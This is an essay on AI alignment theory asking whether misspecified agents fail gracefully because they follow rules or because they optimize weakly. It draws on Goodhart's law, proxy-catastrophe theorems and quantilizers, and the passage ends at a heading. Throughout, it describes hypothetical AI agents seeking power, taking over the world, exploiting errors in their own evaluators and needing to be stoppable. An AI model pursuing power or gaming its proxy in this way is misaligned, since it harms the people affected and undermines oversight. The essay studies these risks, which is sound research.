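# Graceful failure in AI agents: rule-based form or limited optimization strength?

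## What are the two explanations of graceful failure?

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses actions for some purpose. The values it acts on rarely match exactly the ones its designers intended. This mismatch is called value misspecification, and the agent's actual values are a proxy, or imperfect stand-in, for the intended ones. An agent fails gracefully if a small error in its values causes only a small loss, or one from which people can recover.

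Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns an agent that does not fail this way. A maximizer picks whichever available option scores highest on its measure of value. If an error in the measure gives a terrible option the top score, the maximizer takes the terrible option. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, illustrate this with a railway junction. Two trains approach two switches, and the agent can set each switch to "straight" or "turn". The human operators value the setting that sends both trains straight at 0.9. A needless turn by one train is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on the train, and if both turn they crash, which is worth 0. The agent's values agree with the operators' on three of the four settings, but put the crash at 1.0. An agent that set the switches by tossing coins would earn 0.5 on average by the operators' reckoning.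 The agent that maximizes its mostly correct values crashes the trains every time. (The error is small only in the sense that it touches one setting in four. At that setting it is as large as it could be.)

People who live by rules, or who simply try to act well, seem to get into only mild trouble when their principles are slightly wrong. Someone whose idea of honesty is a little off may be tactless, or may tell a few more white lies than their friends would like. Such cases are the basis for the claim that agents which follow rules or act on virtues fail gracefully. The claim has two rival explanations, which have very different implications for how to build a powerful AI.

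### The loyal friend

Matt MacDermott posed the puzzle in April 2025 on the discussion forum LessWrong, in *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven agents?* Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with many different final goals pursue the same few intermediate ones, above all power, because power helps with almost anything. Suppose developers try to build an AI that maximizes human flourishing and accidentally get one that maximizes something subtly different. That could be a disaster, because the best way to maximize the wrong thing may be to take over the world first. MacDermott then imagines that they try to build a loyal friend and get something subtly different, a "schmoyal schmend", and asks why the best way to be one would involve taking over the world.

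MacDermott's virtue-driven agent can plan. A good friend sometimes has to organize a birthday party, which means choosing actions by their results. The planning is an inner loop that serves an outer loop, which tries to embody a trait. The trait need not be admirable. MacDermott is interested in agents that try to be a certain way, as opposed to agents that try to bring about a certain state of the world.

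One participant in the discussion did not find the schmoyal schmend reassuring, arguing that power increases any agent's ability to behave virtuously, so an AI devoted to being an equal partner to others might gather enough power to enforce equality on everybody. The example shows how a harmless-sounding trait could lead to a seizure of power. Whether a real agent would act this way depends on how its devotion to equality enters its decisions and how extensively it searches for ways to promote equality.

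### Form: judging acts instead of outcomes

Form is the way an agent's values enter its choices, whether as a score for outcomes, as rules on acts, or as dispositions that guide its thinking. According to the form explanation, rule-followers and virtuous agents fail gracefully because they choose differently from an outcome-directed agent, which looks for the best future it can reach. An agent with a rule against lying, for example, checks whether the act it is considering is a lie.

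In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that if an agent has long-term goals that are not exactly right, and optimizes for them extremely hard, the result will be roughly worthless by human standards. But he denies that designers need to give an AI such goals and let it pursue them without restraint. He thinks they need an AI that follows instructions and rejects certain acts, such as resisting shutdown or grabbing power. These motivations apply to acts, and Carlsmith thinks they leave much more room for error.

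Carlsmith's main example compares two AIs that differ only in the concept guiding them. One follows the human concept of honesty, and the other follows "schmonesty", which produces honest behaviour throughout training but departs from honesty in certain other cases. Suppose the honest AI is safe partly because it refuses to lie even when a lie would bring it power. Carlsmith argues that the schmonest AI is not unsafe just because its concept differs, since the two concepts may overlap in the new cases that matter, as they did in training. Similarly, two honest people, Bob and Sally, would surely disagree about some far-fetched hypotheticals, but someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation need not conclude that Bob will cheat in it. The example assumes that the honest AI is already safe, so it bears only on how much safety an error in the concept would remove.

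Carlsmith uses an analogy with images to explain why a concept of honesty would tolerate errors better than a concept of human flourishing. Recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph takes a fairly good concept of a cat. Producing the most cat-like image possible takes a much better one, because the result is whatever image the concept rates highest, even if that rating is a mistake. He suggests that rules on acts work more like recognition. An honest person checks that what they are about to say is honest enough and then thinks about other things, rather than searching for the most honest thing anyone could say.

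At the railway junction too, a gap in a rule leaves a bad option open, whereas an error in a score can make that option attractive. Suppose the controller prefers punctual trains and has a rule against dangerous settings, but the designers mistakenly wrote the rule so that it doesn't cover the crash. The trains still go straight through, because the controller's values give it no reason to crash them.

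Carlsmith also argues that optimizing for honesty needn't lead to a takeover, even if an honest agent does ultimately maximize honesty. The most honest act and the most schmonest act may differ quite a lot, but neither has any obvious connection with taking over the world. Long-term goals are dangerous both because the proxy and the intended value diverge at the extremes and because power is useful for nearly every such goal. An agent that picks acts for a property of the acts themselves still faces that divergence, but by default it has no incentive to seek power.

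Other writers attribute the robustness to character and are quite critical of rules. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes both of the usual methods of training agents by reward to behave ethically. It argues that rules are brittle when a situation is ambiguous or conditions change, and that a single number for reward squeezes many values into one target that an agent can game. The paper favours learned dispositions that stay stable as incentives, partners and circumstances change. *Aligning to Virtues* (2026) similarly argues that people who reason from consequences can talk themselves into a white lie far more easily than people with a strong commitment to honesty. Neither paper tests the claim. The first presents a research agenda with stable dispositions as a design aim, and the second offers a plausible observation about human psychology.

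So the form explanation is a family of views that differ on whether rules belong in it. Carlsmith presents his conclusion as a guess. He notes that writers have at least sketched arguments for the fragility of slightly wrong goals, but he knows of no similar argument about slightly wrong standards for acts. That is a fair criticism of the literature, though the lack of an argument for fragility is weak evidence of robustness.

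### Strength: errors that nobody exploits

On the strength explanation, agents fail gracefully because they optimize weakly, rather than because they follow rules. Optimization strength is how far an agent's choices concentrate on the highest-scoring options, compared with a default distribution, which is roughly what would happen without optimization. Agents usually gain strength through search, which means generating options and comparing them before acting. People search little. Someone wondering how to be a good friend this weekend will think of three or four things, all typical of friends. Loyalty and schmoyalty lead to the same choice from that short list. The flaws in the person's idea of friendship do no harm because they concern options the person will never think of.

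The limited-optimization explanation has the advantage of covering people who do not live by rules. A charity manager who sincerely tries to maximize a slightly wrong measure of welfare also does limited damage. She probably has ordinary scruples as well, which may also limit the damage. But if her weak search for ways to raise that measure is enough to keep her harmless, then the honest person's weak search might be enough too, and honesty would add little protection.

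Cross and colleagues formalize this idea. In their model, optimizing power is a number. At zero, the agent leaves the world as it was, and as the number grows, probability concentrates on the states the agent values most. They conclude that designers should not rely on training before deployment alone, and should limit optimization pressure, for instance with quantilizers, which choose at random from among the better options instead of taking the best one. The warning is useful, but every agent in the model has a value function over states of the world, and none is a rule-follower. The model therefore supports the claim that strength makes flawed goals dangerous, but not the claim that rules would fail to help.

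The evidence about virtues under pressure comes from a commenter on *Aligning to Virtues*, who objected that virtue ethics does not avoid Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimizes it. The commenter cited historical cases of extreme ascetics, flagellants, courage that became recklessness, and propriety that became ritual. In each case, people pushed a virtue hard and lost what had made it worth having. The commenter picked these cases to make a point and did not weigh them against less extreme virtuous lives. But the cases do rule out the careless version of the form explanation, which holds that a virtue is immune to over-optimization merely because it is a virtue.

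*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the possibility that honesty, helpfulness and similar motives in people depend on a balance of power, which would not exist between people and a superintelligence. If so, human rule-followers have a good record partly because other people can push back. That would be a limit on what an agent can get away with, which is different from limited search, because an agent can search hard for plans and still be unable to carry them out.

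### Four kinds of agent

An agent may pursue an outcome or follow rules and dispositions, and it may search weakly or strongly. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the agent's values are slightly wrong.

| Agent | If form explains graceful failure | If limited strength explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome goal, weak search | Some extra risk, because the agent leans towards whatever its flawed score favours | Small loss, because the agent rarely finds the options that its score gets wrong |
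| Outcome goal, strong search | Large loss | Large loss |
| Rules or dispositions, weak search | Small loss | Small loss |
| Rules or dispositions, strong search | Small loss | Large loss |

Nearly everything people know from daily life about rule-followers comes from agents with weak search. The two explanations make the same predictions about those agents, and also about a powerful maximizer. An outcome-seeker with weak search provides a partial test. If she did much worse than a rule-follower with equally weak search, that would be evidence for the form explanation. But a defender of that explanation need not predict a catastrophe from someone who can barely plan, so the expected difference is small.

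The two explanations differ on what happens when an agent follows rules but also optimizes strongly. Suppose an agent searches through millions of plans, including many that no human would think of, and discards those that its slightly wrong rules forbid. On the form explanation, it does something odd but tolerable. On the strength explanation, the search finds a harmful plan that the rules mistakenly allow, and the agent carries it out.

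Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that an AI with a long-term goal and a rule against lying may find a way to take power that does not count as lying, a problem known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. He worries most when the AI has very many routes to power, because closing a few of them then changes little. He is relatively optimistic mainly about AIs of intermediate capability whose routes to power people have managed to restrict. That optimism is sensible, but it means that one of the best statements of the form explanation relies partly on limits on what the agent can do.

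### Why form is hard to define

The table assumes that an observer can tell a rule-follower from an outcome-seeker. There is a well-known obstacle. Take any policy, that is, any assignment of acts to situations. For each complete history *h* of the world, define a utility function by

*U*(*h*) = 1 if every act of the agent in *h* is the one that the policy prescribes, and *U*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

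The policy maximizes *U*. By this construction, the scrupulous truth-teller and a thermostat are both maximizers. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show which form an agent has, because any behaviour can be described as maximizing something.

The participants in MacDermott's thread disagreed about how much this matters. One held that anything that outputs decisions implies a utility function, and another replied that this is true only in a boring sense. A mathematical result supports the reply. If the utility function depends only on states of the world, and not on whole histories of acts, then some policies do not maximize any utility function except a constant one, which every policy maximizes because it rates all states alike.

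Another comment in the thread gives an example. The world consists of three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*, and some of the agent's actions set *y* directly. The agent's policy is to copy some function of *x*, *f*(*x*), into *y*. If *x* is an event and *y* is a log, this policy is the modest virtue of passing on information. The virtue can be restated as the outcome goal of minimizing the difference between *f*(*x*) and *y*, but an agent with that goal may find that it can manipulate *x*, changing the facts to fit the log. The two descriptions predict the same behavior while the agent can affect only *y*, and different behavior once it finds a way to affect *x*.

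Inferring a utility function from an agent's choices also has a problem. The standard method finds the outcomes the agent likes best and least, then rates every other option by the odds at which the agent would swap it for a gamble between those two. This works if the agent knows what its options contain. Suppose one option leads to ice cream, which the agent wants most, but the agent isn't smart enough to see this and takes a small sum of money instead. The fitted function will rank the money higher. If the agent became smarter, it would choose the ice cream and so score worse on the function that was meant to describe it. This is a serious defect for the question of graceful failure, because the dispute is about what happens when ability rises, and the fitted function describes the agent at only one level of ability.

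A better definition has to look at how the agent reasons. Peli Grietzer offers one in The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay on virtue and AI alignment which also warns against the redescription trick, under the name "notational consequentializing". Let an agent be considering an act *c*, and let *w* be a complete course of events. The agent is consequentialist if its ideal reasoning is an expected-utility calculation in which the value of *w* has low sensitivity to whether the agent itself performs *c*, holding everything else in *w* constant. In symbols, for such an agent

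*U*(*w* with *c*) ≈ *U*(*w* without *c*).

Lying illustrates the test. Suppose a course of events contains thousands of lies by many people, and we change only whether this agent tells one of them. The change barely matters to an agent that wants as few lies in the world as possible, because the total moves by only one, but it is decisive for an agent with a prohibition on lying. Only the lie-minimizer counts as a consequentialist under this test. If the choice is between telling one lie now and telling five later, the lie-minimizer lies now, while an agent with a prohibition, as Carlsmith describes it, may refuse even though it can foresee the five. He adds that one could still give the truth-teller a utility function at every moment if the function is allowed to change, so that at noon it concerns not lying at noon, and a minute later it concerns not lying then.

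Grietzer calls the test semi-formal, and it has limits. "Low sensitivity" has no threshold, so form becomes a matter of degree. The test also refers to an agent's ideal reasoning, which is hard to observe in a neural network. And Grietzer allows that a virtuous agent's deliberation may still count as expected-utility maximization, with an unnatural-looking utility function that mixes acts with outcomes. Calling an agent a rule-follower is then a guess that rules describe it more simply than such a function does and will keep predicting its choices when it has more options. That seems enough to keep the question meaningful. The test doesn't measure how hard an agent searches, so strong and weak searchers can fall on either side of it, as the table requires.

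### Search, aim and evaluator

The word "optimize" causes much of the confusion because it covers three separate matters: how much an agent searches, what it searches for, and whether its own evaluator becomes a target. In MacDermott's thread, somebody asked how an agent could take virtuous actions without optimizing for taking them. MacDermott replied by describing two agents. One works hard now to secure its ability to embody a virtue in the future. The other embodies the virtue now and accepts that it may be less able to do so later. Neither is described as the better planner, but they plan for different things, and only the first has an evident use for power.

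An agent's time horizon can also limit the damage it does. Another participant imagined a superintelligent child who wants as much candy as possible over the next ten minutes and does not care what happens afterwards. The child has an outcome goal and could search very well, so both explanations in the table predict a large loss. The child might wreck a shop, but conquering the world to expand candy production would waste the ten minutes.

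The evaluator is the part of an agent that judges plans, for example as loyal or dishonest. An agent can use these judgements while it looks for ways to help a friend. If it instead searches for the plan with the highest rating, it will favour plans that exploit the evaluator's mistakes, and it will exploit them more effectively the longer it searches. Like the flagellants, a person who seeks ever higher marks for piety has turned their own standard into a target, unlike someone who puts equal ingenuity into feeding the poor, even if both would say that they act from piety.

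On this view, Carlsmith's comparison of cats is mostly about the evaluator. The maximally cat-like image goes wrong because the search is aimed at the concept of a cat, and an agent can also aim its search at a rule. Carlsmith raises this worry about absolute prohibitions. An AI that gives infinite weight to a rule against lying may become obsessed with minimizing the probability that anything it does counts as a lie. Such an AI would still be maximizing a score, even though its values would have the form of a rule.

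A third position is that form matters because it directs optimization. An agent may search very hard and remain safe if its values determine what it searches for and which kinds of plan it considers. MacDermott's inner and outer loops are one model of this. Grietzer offers another, in which people devoted to a practice such as science try to shape its future through good work in the practice, so their standard of excellence filters out fraud and bribery without limiting effort. Carlsmith's instruction-following AI also fits, since it pursues a distant outcome when told to because that is what following the instruction consists in, not because it values the outcome for its own sake.

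A commenter on MacDermott's post pointed out an obvious weakness in this position. Describing a powerful planner as working "in service" of a virtue hides most of the difficulty, since anyone who could arrange that could probably get the planner to serve people directly. Some of the planner's tasks will also be hard and open-ended, and the best plan for those often includes gaining power. MacDermott answered that serving a virtue might narrow the range of actions the agent considers for a task, but admitted that he still needed to explain how in more detail. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises another concern, that if an agent has both desires for outcomes and virtue-like desires, the desires for outcomes may eventually suppress the others. It also says that an advanced AI needs both.

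According to the third position, whether a strong rule-follower fails gracefully depends on how its rules affect its search. If the agent searches hard for a way to reach some goal and its rules only limit how it may do so, it will tend to find the errors in the rules, and the strength explanation will be right about that agent. If its standards shape what it looks for, searching harder should mostly lead it to better ways of being a schmoyal schmend, and the small error in its idea of friendship should stay small.

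## Why does a slightly wrong goal do more harm the harder it is pursued?

An agent that chooses almost at random rarely picks the options whose value it badly misjudges, so its errors do little harm. As it becomes more selective, it first drops options that people would also consider poor, which benefits everyone. Once most of those are gone, it can raise its score only by moving to the very top of its own ranking, and if some options are there by mistake, it will find them. This is the formal case for the strength explanation, and it requires a way to measure optimization strength.

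Cross and colleagues begin with a set of possible states of the world, a default distribution *p* over them, and a value function *g* that gives the agent's score for each state. They define an optimizer as a procedure that takes *p*, *g* and a strength *k* and returns a new distribution. Zero strength leaves *p* unchanged, raising *k* never lowers the expected score, and as *k* grows without limit, nearly all the probability ends up on states that score close to the maximum. Many procedures fit this definition, including one that jumps to the best state as soon as *k* rises above zero.

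A more gradual example is the Boltzmann optimizer, whose formula comes from statistical physics:

*P*ₖ(*x*) = *p*(*x*) · exp(*k* · *g*(*x*)) / *Z*ₖ

Here exp(*u*) means e to the power *u*, and *Z*ₖ is the sum of the top line over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. When we compare two states, *Z*ₖ cancels:

*P*ₖ(*x*) / *P*ₖ(*y*) = [*p*(*x*) / *p*(*y*)] · exp(*k* · [*g*(*x*) − *g*(*y*)])

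As *k* rises, the odds between two states shift exponentially from their default level towards the state the agent prefers, so even a slight preference eventually dominates. If the agent scores one state 0.1 above another, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring state roughly double each time *k* rises by 7.

The formula describes only the results of optimization, so two agents with the same *k* might work quite differently inside.

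### The trains at different strengths

Recall that people at the railway junction value the settings at 0.9 (both straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one needless turn) and 0 (crash), and that the agent differs only in scoring the crash at 1.0. Tossing coins would crash the trains a quarter of the time, so let us suppose a more careful default, with a probability of 0.33 for each of the safe settings and 0.01 for the crash. The Boltzmann formula then gives these results:

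| Strength *k* | Both straight | One needless turn | Crash | Expected human value | Agent's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 66% | 1% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 67% | 30% | 3% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 82% | 12% | 7% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 80% | 1% | 18% | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 18% | 0% | 82% | 0.16 | 0.98 |

Up to about *k* = 10, the agent mostly replaces needless turns with straight runs. Crashes also become more common, but the gain in punctuality outweighs them. By *k* = 20, hardly any needless turns remain, so the agent can raise its score only by replacing straight runs with crashes. Each replacement adds 0.1 to its score but makes the outcome 0.9 worse for people. The odds of a crash against a straight run are exp(0.1*k*)/33, and they reach one to one at about *k* = 35.

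In general, the slope of expected human value with respect to *k* is the covariance between human value and the agent's score, taken over the distribution the agent has reached at that strength. At *k* = 0 the covariance is about 0.04, so increasing *k* helps at first. The covariance falls to zero near *k* = 9, where human value peaks at just under 0.82, and is negative beyond that. The agent's scores stay the same throughout, but the covariance changes sign because the agent has moved its choices away from the settings where its scores visibly agreed with human value.

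A designer who checked the default distribution would therefore have found a healthy positive correlation and learned little about what happens at *k* = 50. The agent's own score would not have revealed the problem either, since it rises from 0.67 to 0.98. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes more generally that designers need to validate a proxy under the selection pressure it will actually face.

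A safer default helps less than one might expect. Suppose the crash had a default probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred. The even point would move from *k* = 35 to about *k* = 127. Making the crash ten thousand times rarer buys less than four times as much strength, because the agent's preference multiplies the odds exponentially. (A quantilizer avoids this by capping how many times it can multiply any option's default probability.)

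For a maximizer, an error matters only if it lifts a bad option above the best good one. If the agent had scored the crash at 0.85, the score would still have been far too high, yet a perfect maximizer would have sent both trains straight through every time.

### How small does the error have to be?

Cross and colleagues ask how strict a test of an agent's values must be to rule out the worst cases. They call a proxy catastrophic if strong enough optimization lowers expected human value to the value of the worst state, regardless of the default distribution or the optimizer the agent uses.

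In their finite model, designers check that the agent's values match human values on all but a fraction β of the states. Suppose that people do not rate all states alike and rate none of them a perfect 1. Then a catastrophic proxy can pass the test if and only if

β ≥ 1 / |*X*|,

where |*X*| is the number of states. In other words, a test that permits a single disagreement can let a catastrophe through. The construction is the one in the railway example: copy the human values and raise the worst state to 1.

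If people do regard some states as perfect, the designers have more room for error. With *m* perfect states, and human values that take at least three different levels, the threshold rises to (*m* + 1)/|*X*|. A catastrophic agent now has to misjudge every perfect state as well, since otherwise one of them could rank as high as the disaster. This seems right, because someone who would be happy with any of a thousand outcomes is harder to disappoint than someone who wants exactly one.

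The threshold soon becomes impractical when few states are perfect. A test that tolerates no errors is practical for two switches, which have only four settings. But a yard with twenty switches has over a million settings, and one wrong score is enough to fail the test.

Their continuous model gives an even worse result. The world is a point in a box with some number of dimensions, and value functions are continuous and run from 0 to 1. Designers sample states and accept a proxy if its score differs from the human value by more than a chosen tolerance in less than a chosen share of cases. For any tolerance and share above zero, some catastrophic proxy passes this test. One example is the human value function with a spike added at its lowest point, so that the worst state gets the top score. The spike must have some width because the function is continuous, but it can be thin enough that sampling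 almost always misses it. If testers knew the worst state, they could check it directly and rule out total catastrophe, but a spike right beside it could still bring human value arbitrarily close to the minimum.

These theorems show that a bad proxy exists, but not that training would produce one. The proof deliberately puts the error in the worst possible place, and nothing in ordinary training aims errors there. Cross and colleagues describe the spiked function as unnatural, and expect that the most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned with people.

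Estimating how likely a catastrophe is requires a probability distribution over the proxies that training might yield. An obvious candidate gives simpler functions higher probability. But Cross (2026), in *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal companion to the paper, warns that simplicity depends on which idealized computer is used to measure it, and that this choice can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as one likes. So although the theorems refute the claim that an agent is safe because its values passed such a test, they are poor evidence that the agent is probably dangerous.

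The same post mentions a test that does work. Suppose the agent's score *g* is within ε of human value *f* at every state, with no exceptions. Let *x* be the state a maximizer picks and *y* the one people would have picked. Then

*f*(*x*) ≥ *g*(*x*) − ε ≥ *g*(*y*) − ε ≥ *f*(*y*) − 2ε.

If the error is at most ε everywhere, even a perfect maximizer loses at most 2ε, so it fails gracefully when ε is small. Cross says designers could hardly guarantee a small error everywhere, because one local change to either function can break that condition. Much of the disagreement about "slightly wrong" goals is over whether the phrase means wrong by a little everywhere or wrong in a few places.

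### When does selection favour errors?

Although training does not aim errors at bad states, selection can do some of the aiming afterwards. Write an option's proxy score as

*M* = *G* + ξ,

where *G* is its true value and ξ is the error. An agent that keeps only options with high *M* favours options with high *G* and also options with high ξ, much as a college that admits only the top exam scorers gets students who are both able and lucky. This is the simplest mechanism of Goodhart's law. How much harm it does depends on which of the two, value or error, is more likely to produce an extreme score.

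El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimizing harder depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Their proofs assume that the error is independent of the true goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and work through two cases. They model optimization as considering only options that score above a threshold *m*, and then raising *m*.

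In the milder case, the goal and the error follow a joint normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, whose tails are thin. If the goal varies more than the error, then for large *m*

E[*G* | *M* > *m*] ≈ *m* · (Var *G* + Cov) / (Var *G* + Var ξ + 2 Cov),

where Cov is the covariance between goal and error. Suppose the two are independent and the goal has three times the variance of the error. Then three quarters of an extreme score is real value, and the harder the agent pushes, the better the outcome for people. The agent gets less than its score suggests, but it never does harm. Something is still lost, because among the very top scorers the correlation between score and true value falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of the law.

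In the other case, the error has a heavy tail, so huge errors are rare but far more common than huge amounts of true value, and large errors tend to go with low true value. An extremely high score then almost always comes from an enormous error. As *m* rises, the expected true value falls towards zero, its minimum in this model. A somewhat lighter tail makes true value vanish faster in this example, because of how the error depends on the goal, so heavier tails are not always worse.

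In the railway example, scores stop at 1, so the distribution has essentially no tails. The equivalent measure is the share of top-scoring states that got their score by mistake. Here that share is 100%, because the only top-scoring state is a crash.

Selecting on a noisy score is only one way a proxy can fail. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The exam is an example of regressional failure. In extremal failure, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. Causal failure occurs when someone acts on the proxy in a way that does nothing for the goal, as when a patient warms the thermometer. Adversarial failure requires another party who games the measure.

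The extremal variety is perhaps the most important for a trained AI system. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how it arises. Designers train an evaluator on examples, and at first higher scores go with better work. Strong optimization then pushes the system towards outputs that were rare among those examples. On this account, the evaluator makes larger errors on such outputs because it has had little training on what good work looks like there, and superficial features dominate the score.

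*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that designers can't find out in advance which form of Goodhart's law they face, because the tail of the error depends on the true goal, which nobody can write down. It infers that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers should set a limit on optimization before they reach the breaking point. The claim that designers can't know is convincing, but the inference is weaker, since ignorance of the tail is a reason for caution and not evidence that the tail is heavy. The paper does give one reason for pessimism, that errors can grow along any of the many dimensions a proxy leaves unconstrained, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is more careful, noting that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful or every increase in optimization a loss.

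### Values the goal leaves out

So far the proxy has been a distorted copy of the full human value function, but a goal can also leave things out. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied this case in an influential 2020 model. In the model, the world has several features, all of them good, and limited resources mean that increasing one eventually requires reducing another. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy includes only some of them. An agent that fully maximizes the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on those features could be used to raise the proxy instead.

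Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a mathematical condition under which, they claimed, pursuing a slightly wrong goal ever harder ends in disaster. Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that they chose the wrong condition. Their condition requires, roughly, that the set of feasible states meeting a given standard of goodness is bounded, however low the standard.

Neth objects that the condition is too weak to show that optimizing the proxy does harm. Suppose people care about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, with true utility *x* + *y*, and any combination is possible if 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20 and neither feature is below zero. This example meets the condition. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends up at about *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0. If the world started at (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25. But if it started at (2, 2), utility rises from 4 to 4.25, because beauty can fall by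 only 2 before it reaches zero.

The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. Surely a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. (The railway values have such a limit, at 0.)

Neth proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, the best feasible states all contain more than the minimum of some feature the proxy omits. Maximizing the proxy therefore misses the best outcome, though it may still beat doing nothing. Under Actual Balance, the current world contains more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and any feasible world with only the minimum of that feature would be worse. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than when they started. For example, a university department that maximizes its publication count will eventually end up worse off if its papers currently have some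 significance and no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing it.

I think these conditions are better because they tie the harm to a question we can ask about a real case, which is whether the goal ignores anything whose loss would outweigh every gain. But they describe only the end state of optimization, not how quickly an agent reaches it. They also don't cover a proxy that includes every feature but weighs them wrongly.

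Cross and colleagues take up that last case in their third model, where the agent values everything people value, but at different rates of exchange. They imagine an agent that runs a restaurant's kitchen and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can buy good ingredients for a few meals or cheap ones for many. The agent never wastes resources, so it ends up at an efficient point, where more of one good means less of the other. It may be any such point, including the one where the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction falls to nothing. The worst possible outcome is the efficient point that people like least. How bad that is depends on which trade-offs are possible, so including every value in the goal limits the damage in some worlds and hardly at all in others.

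Neth also considers a practical remedy he calls "chill optimization", which is to pursue the proxy, watch whether things are really getting better, and stop when they are not. At the junction this would mean stopping near *k* = 9. The remedy requires an agent that lets people stop it and somebody who can tell that true value has started to fall, which is difficult even for a careful observer when effects are delayed.

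### How much would designers have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyzes the problem in terms of information. A designer has a true reward function, which assigns each outcome a value between −1 and 1, and gives the agent an imperfect proxy for it. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, so its only flaw is that it has the wrong goal.

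Marklund and colleagues use two baselines. An uninformed policy reflects no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. An uninformed reward is an arbitrary goal, which a fully informed agent then maximizes. In their example, if an untrained neural network controls a humanoid robot's joints, the robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. If a superintelligent robot instead maximizes the output of an untrained network that turns camera images into rewards, its competence makes it dangerous, because it may rearrange the world to produce some meaningless pattern. The paper counts a result as catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold *V*† that lies between the two baselines.

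Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must carry about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/*a*) · *D*(*V*†, *v*)

Here *v* is close to the true reward that an arbitrary goal would yield (its mean plus half its standard deviation). *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and grows as *v* approaches zero. *a* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments.

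The two factors multiply because the designer has to write the reward before knowing which outcomes the environment will permit. Any single safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the designer needs a list of about 1/*a* safe outcomes to make it likely that one is available. For an agent that maintains software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

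The bound depends heavily on those figures. With *V*† = 0.5, *v* = 0.001 and *a* = one in a million, it is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is far less than designers already supply in training. Half a megabyte may not be enough, since this is only a lower bound. But the conclusion that safe goals need a prohibitive amount of information depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare or hard to reach, and the theorem does not establish that they are.

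It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent learns nothing about one outcome from another. Human values don't fit this assumption, since someone who objects to one train crash will object to the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward throughout each group and independent rewards between groups. They argue that the bound can stay just as high, assuming the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together. If a group were broad enough for the agent to reach it in almost any environment, *a* would be close to 1 and the multiplier would disappear. "No crashes" is a group of that kind, but it includes many other disasters, so its members do not all deserve the same reward. The main question seems to be whether any safe groups are both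 broad and uniform in reward.

The paper's other main result concerns agents that optimize less. Marklund and colleagues let the agent choose a distribution over policies that maximizes

λ · (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from a default distribution),

where the default spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies. The solution is the Boltzmann formula again, with policies in place of states and λ in place of *k*. They prove that, however few bits the designer can convey, there is a proxy within that budget and a strength λ above zero at which the agent does better than any uninformed policy. The one condition is that some of the default policies are in fact better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

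The proof uses a proxy made of a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus independent noise. The noise has no consistent direction, so the first small increase in λ favours policies with higher true reward. This is the same effect as the positive covariance at *k* = 0 in the railway example. Like the spike, it is an existence result, which shows that a proxy can help at first but not that a given proxy will. It also does not show a designer where to stop.

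Every reward in these theorems depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist and contrast them with deontological objectives, which depend directly on the agent's actions, as when a designer trains a system to imitate what people do. The theorems don't cover deontological objectives, so they are consistent both with the view that rules protect a strong optimizer and with the view that rules would fail in the same way. But the Boltzmann formula works for any score, so it would also apply to an agent that turned a rule such as honesty into a score to maximize.

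Judging an agent's acts would also require some idea of which acts are good, whereas a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Marklund and colleagues think that the great promise of superintelligence is that it could do what people do not know how to do, and that this depends on rewarding outcomes.

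## Does a weak optimizer fail gracefully without any rules?

One way to test limited strength on its own is to give an agent a flawed score for outcomes, no rules, and a cap on how hard it can pursue the score. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed such an agent in 2015 and called it a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's summary of her work, gives the example of a program designed to make money on the stock market, with a goal that ignores whether it crashes the market. Taylor wanted an agent that could use such an incomplete goal without going to extremes.

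### How a quantilizer limits harm

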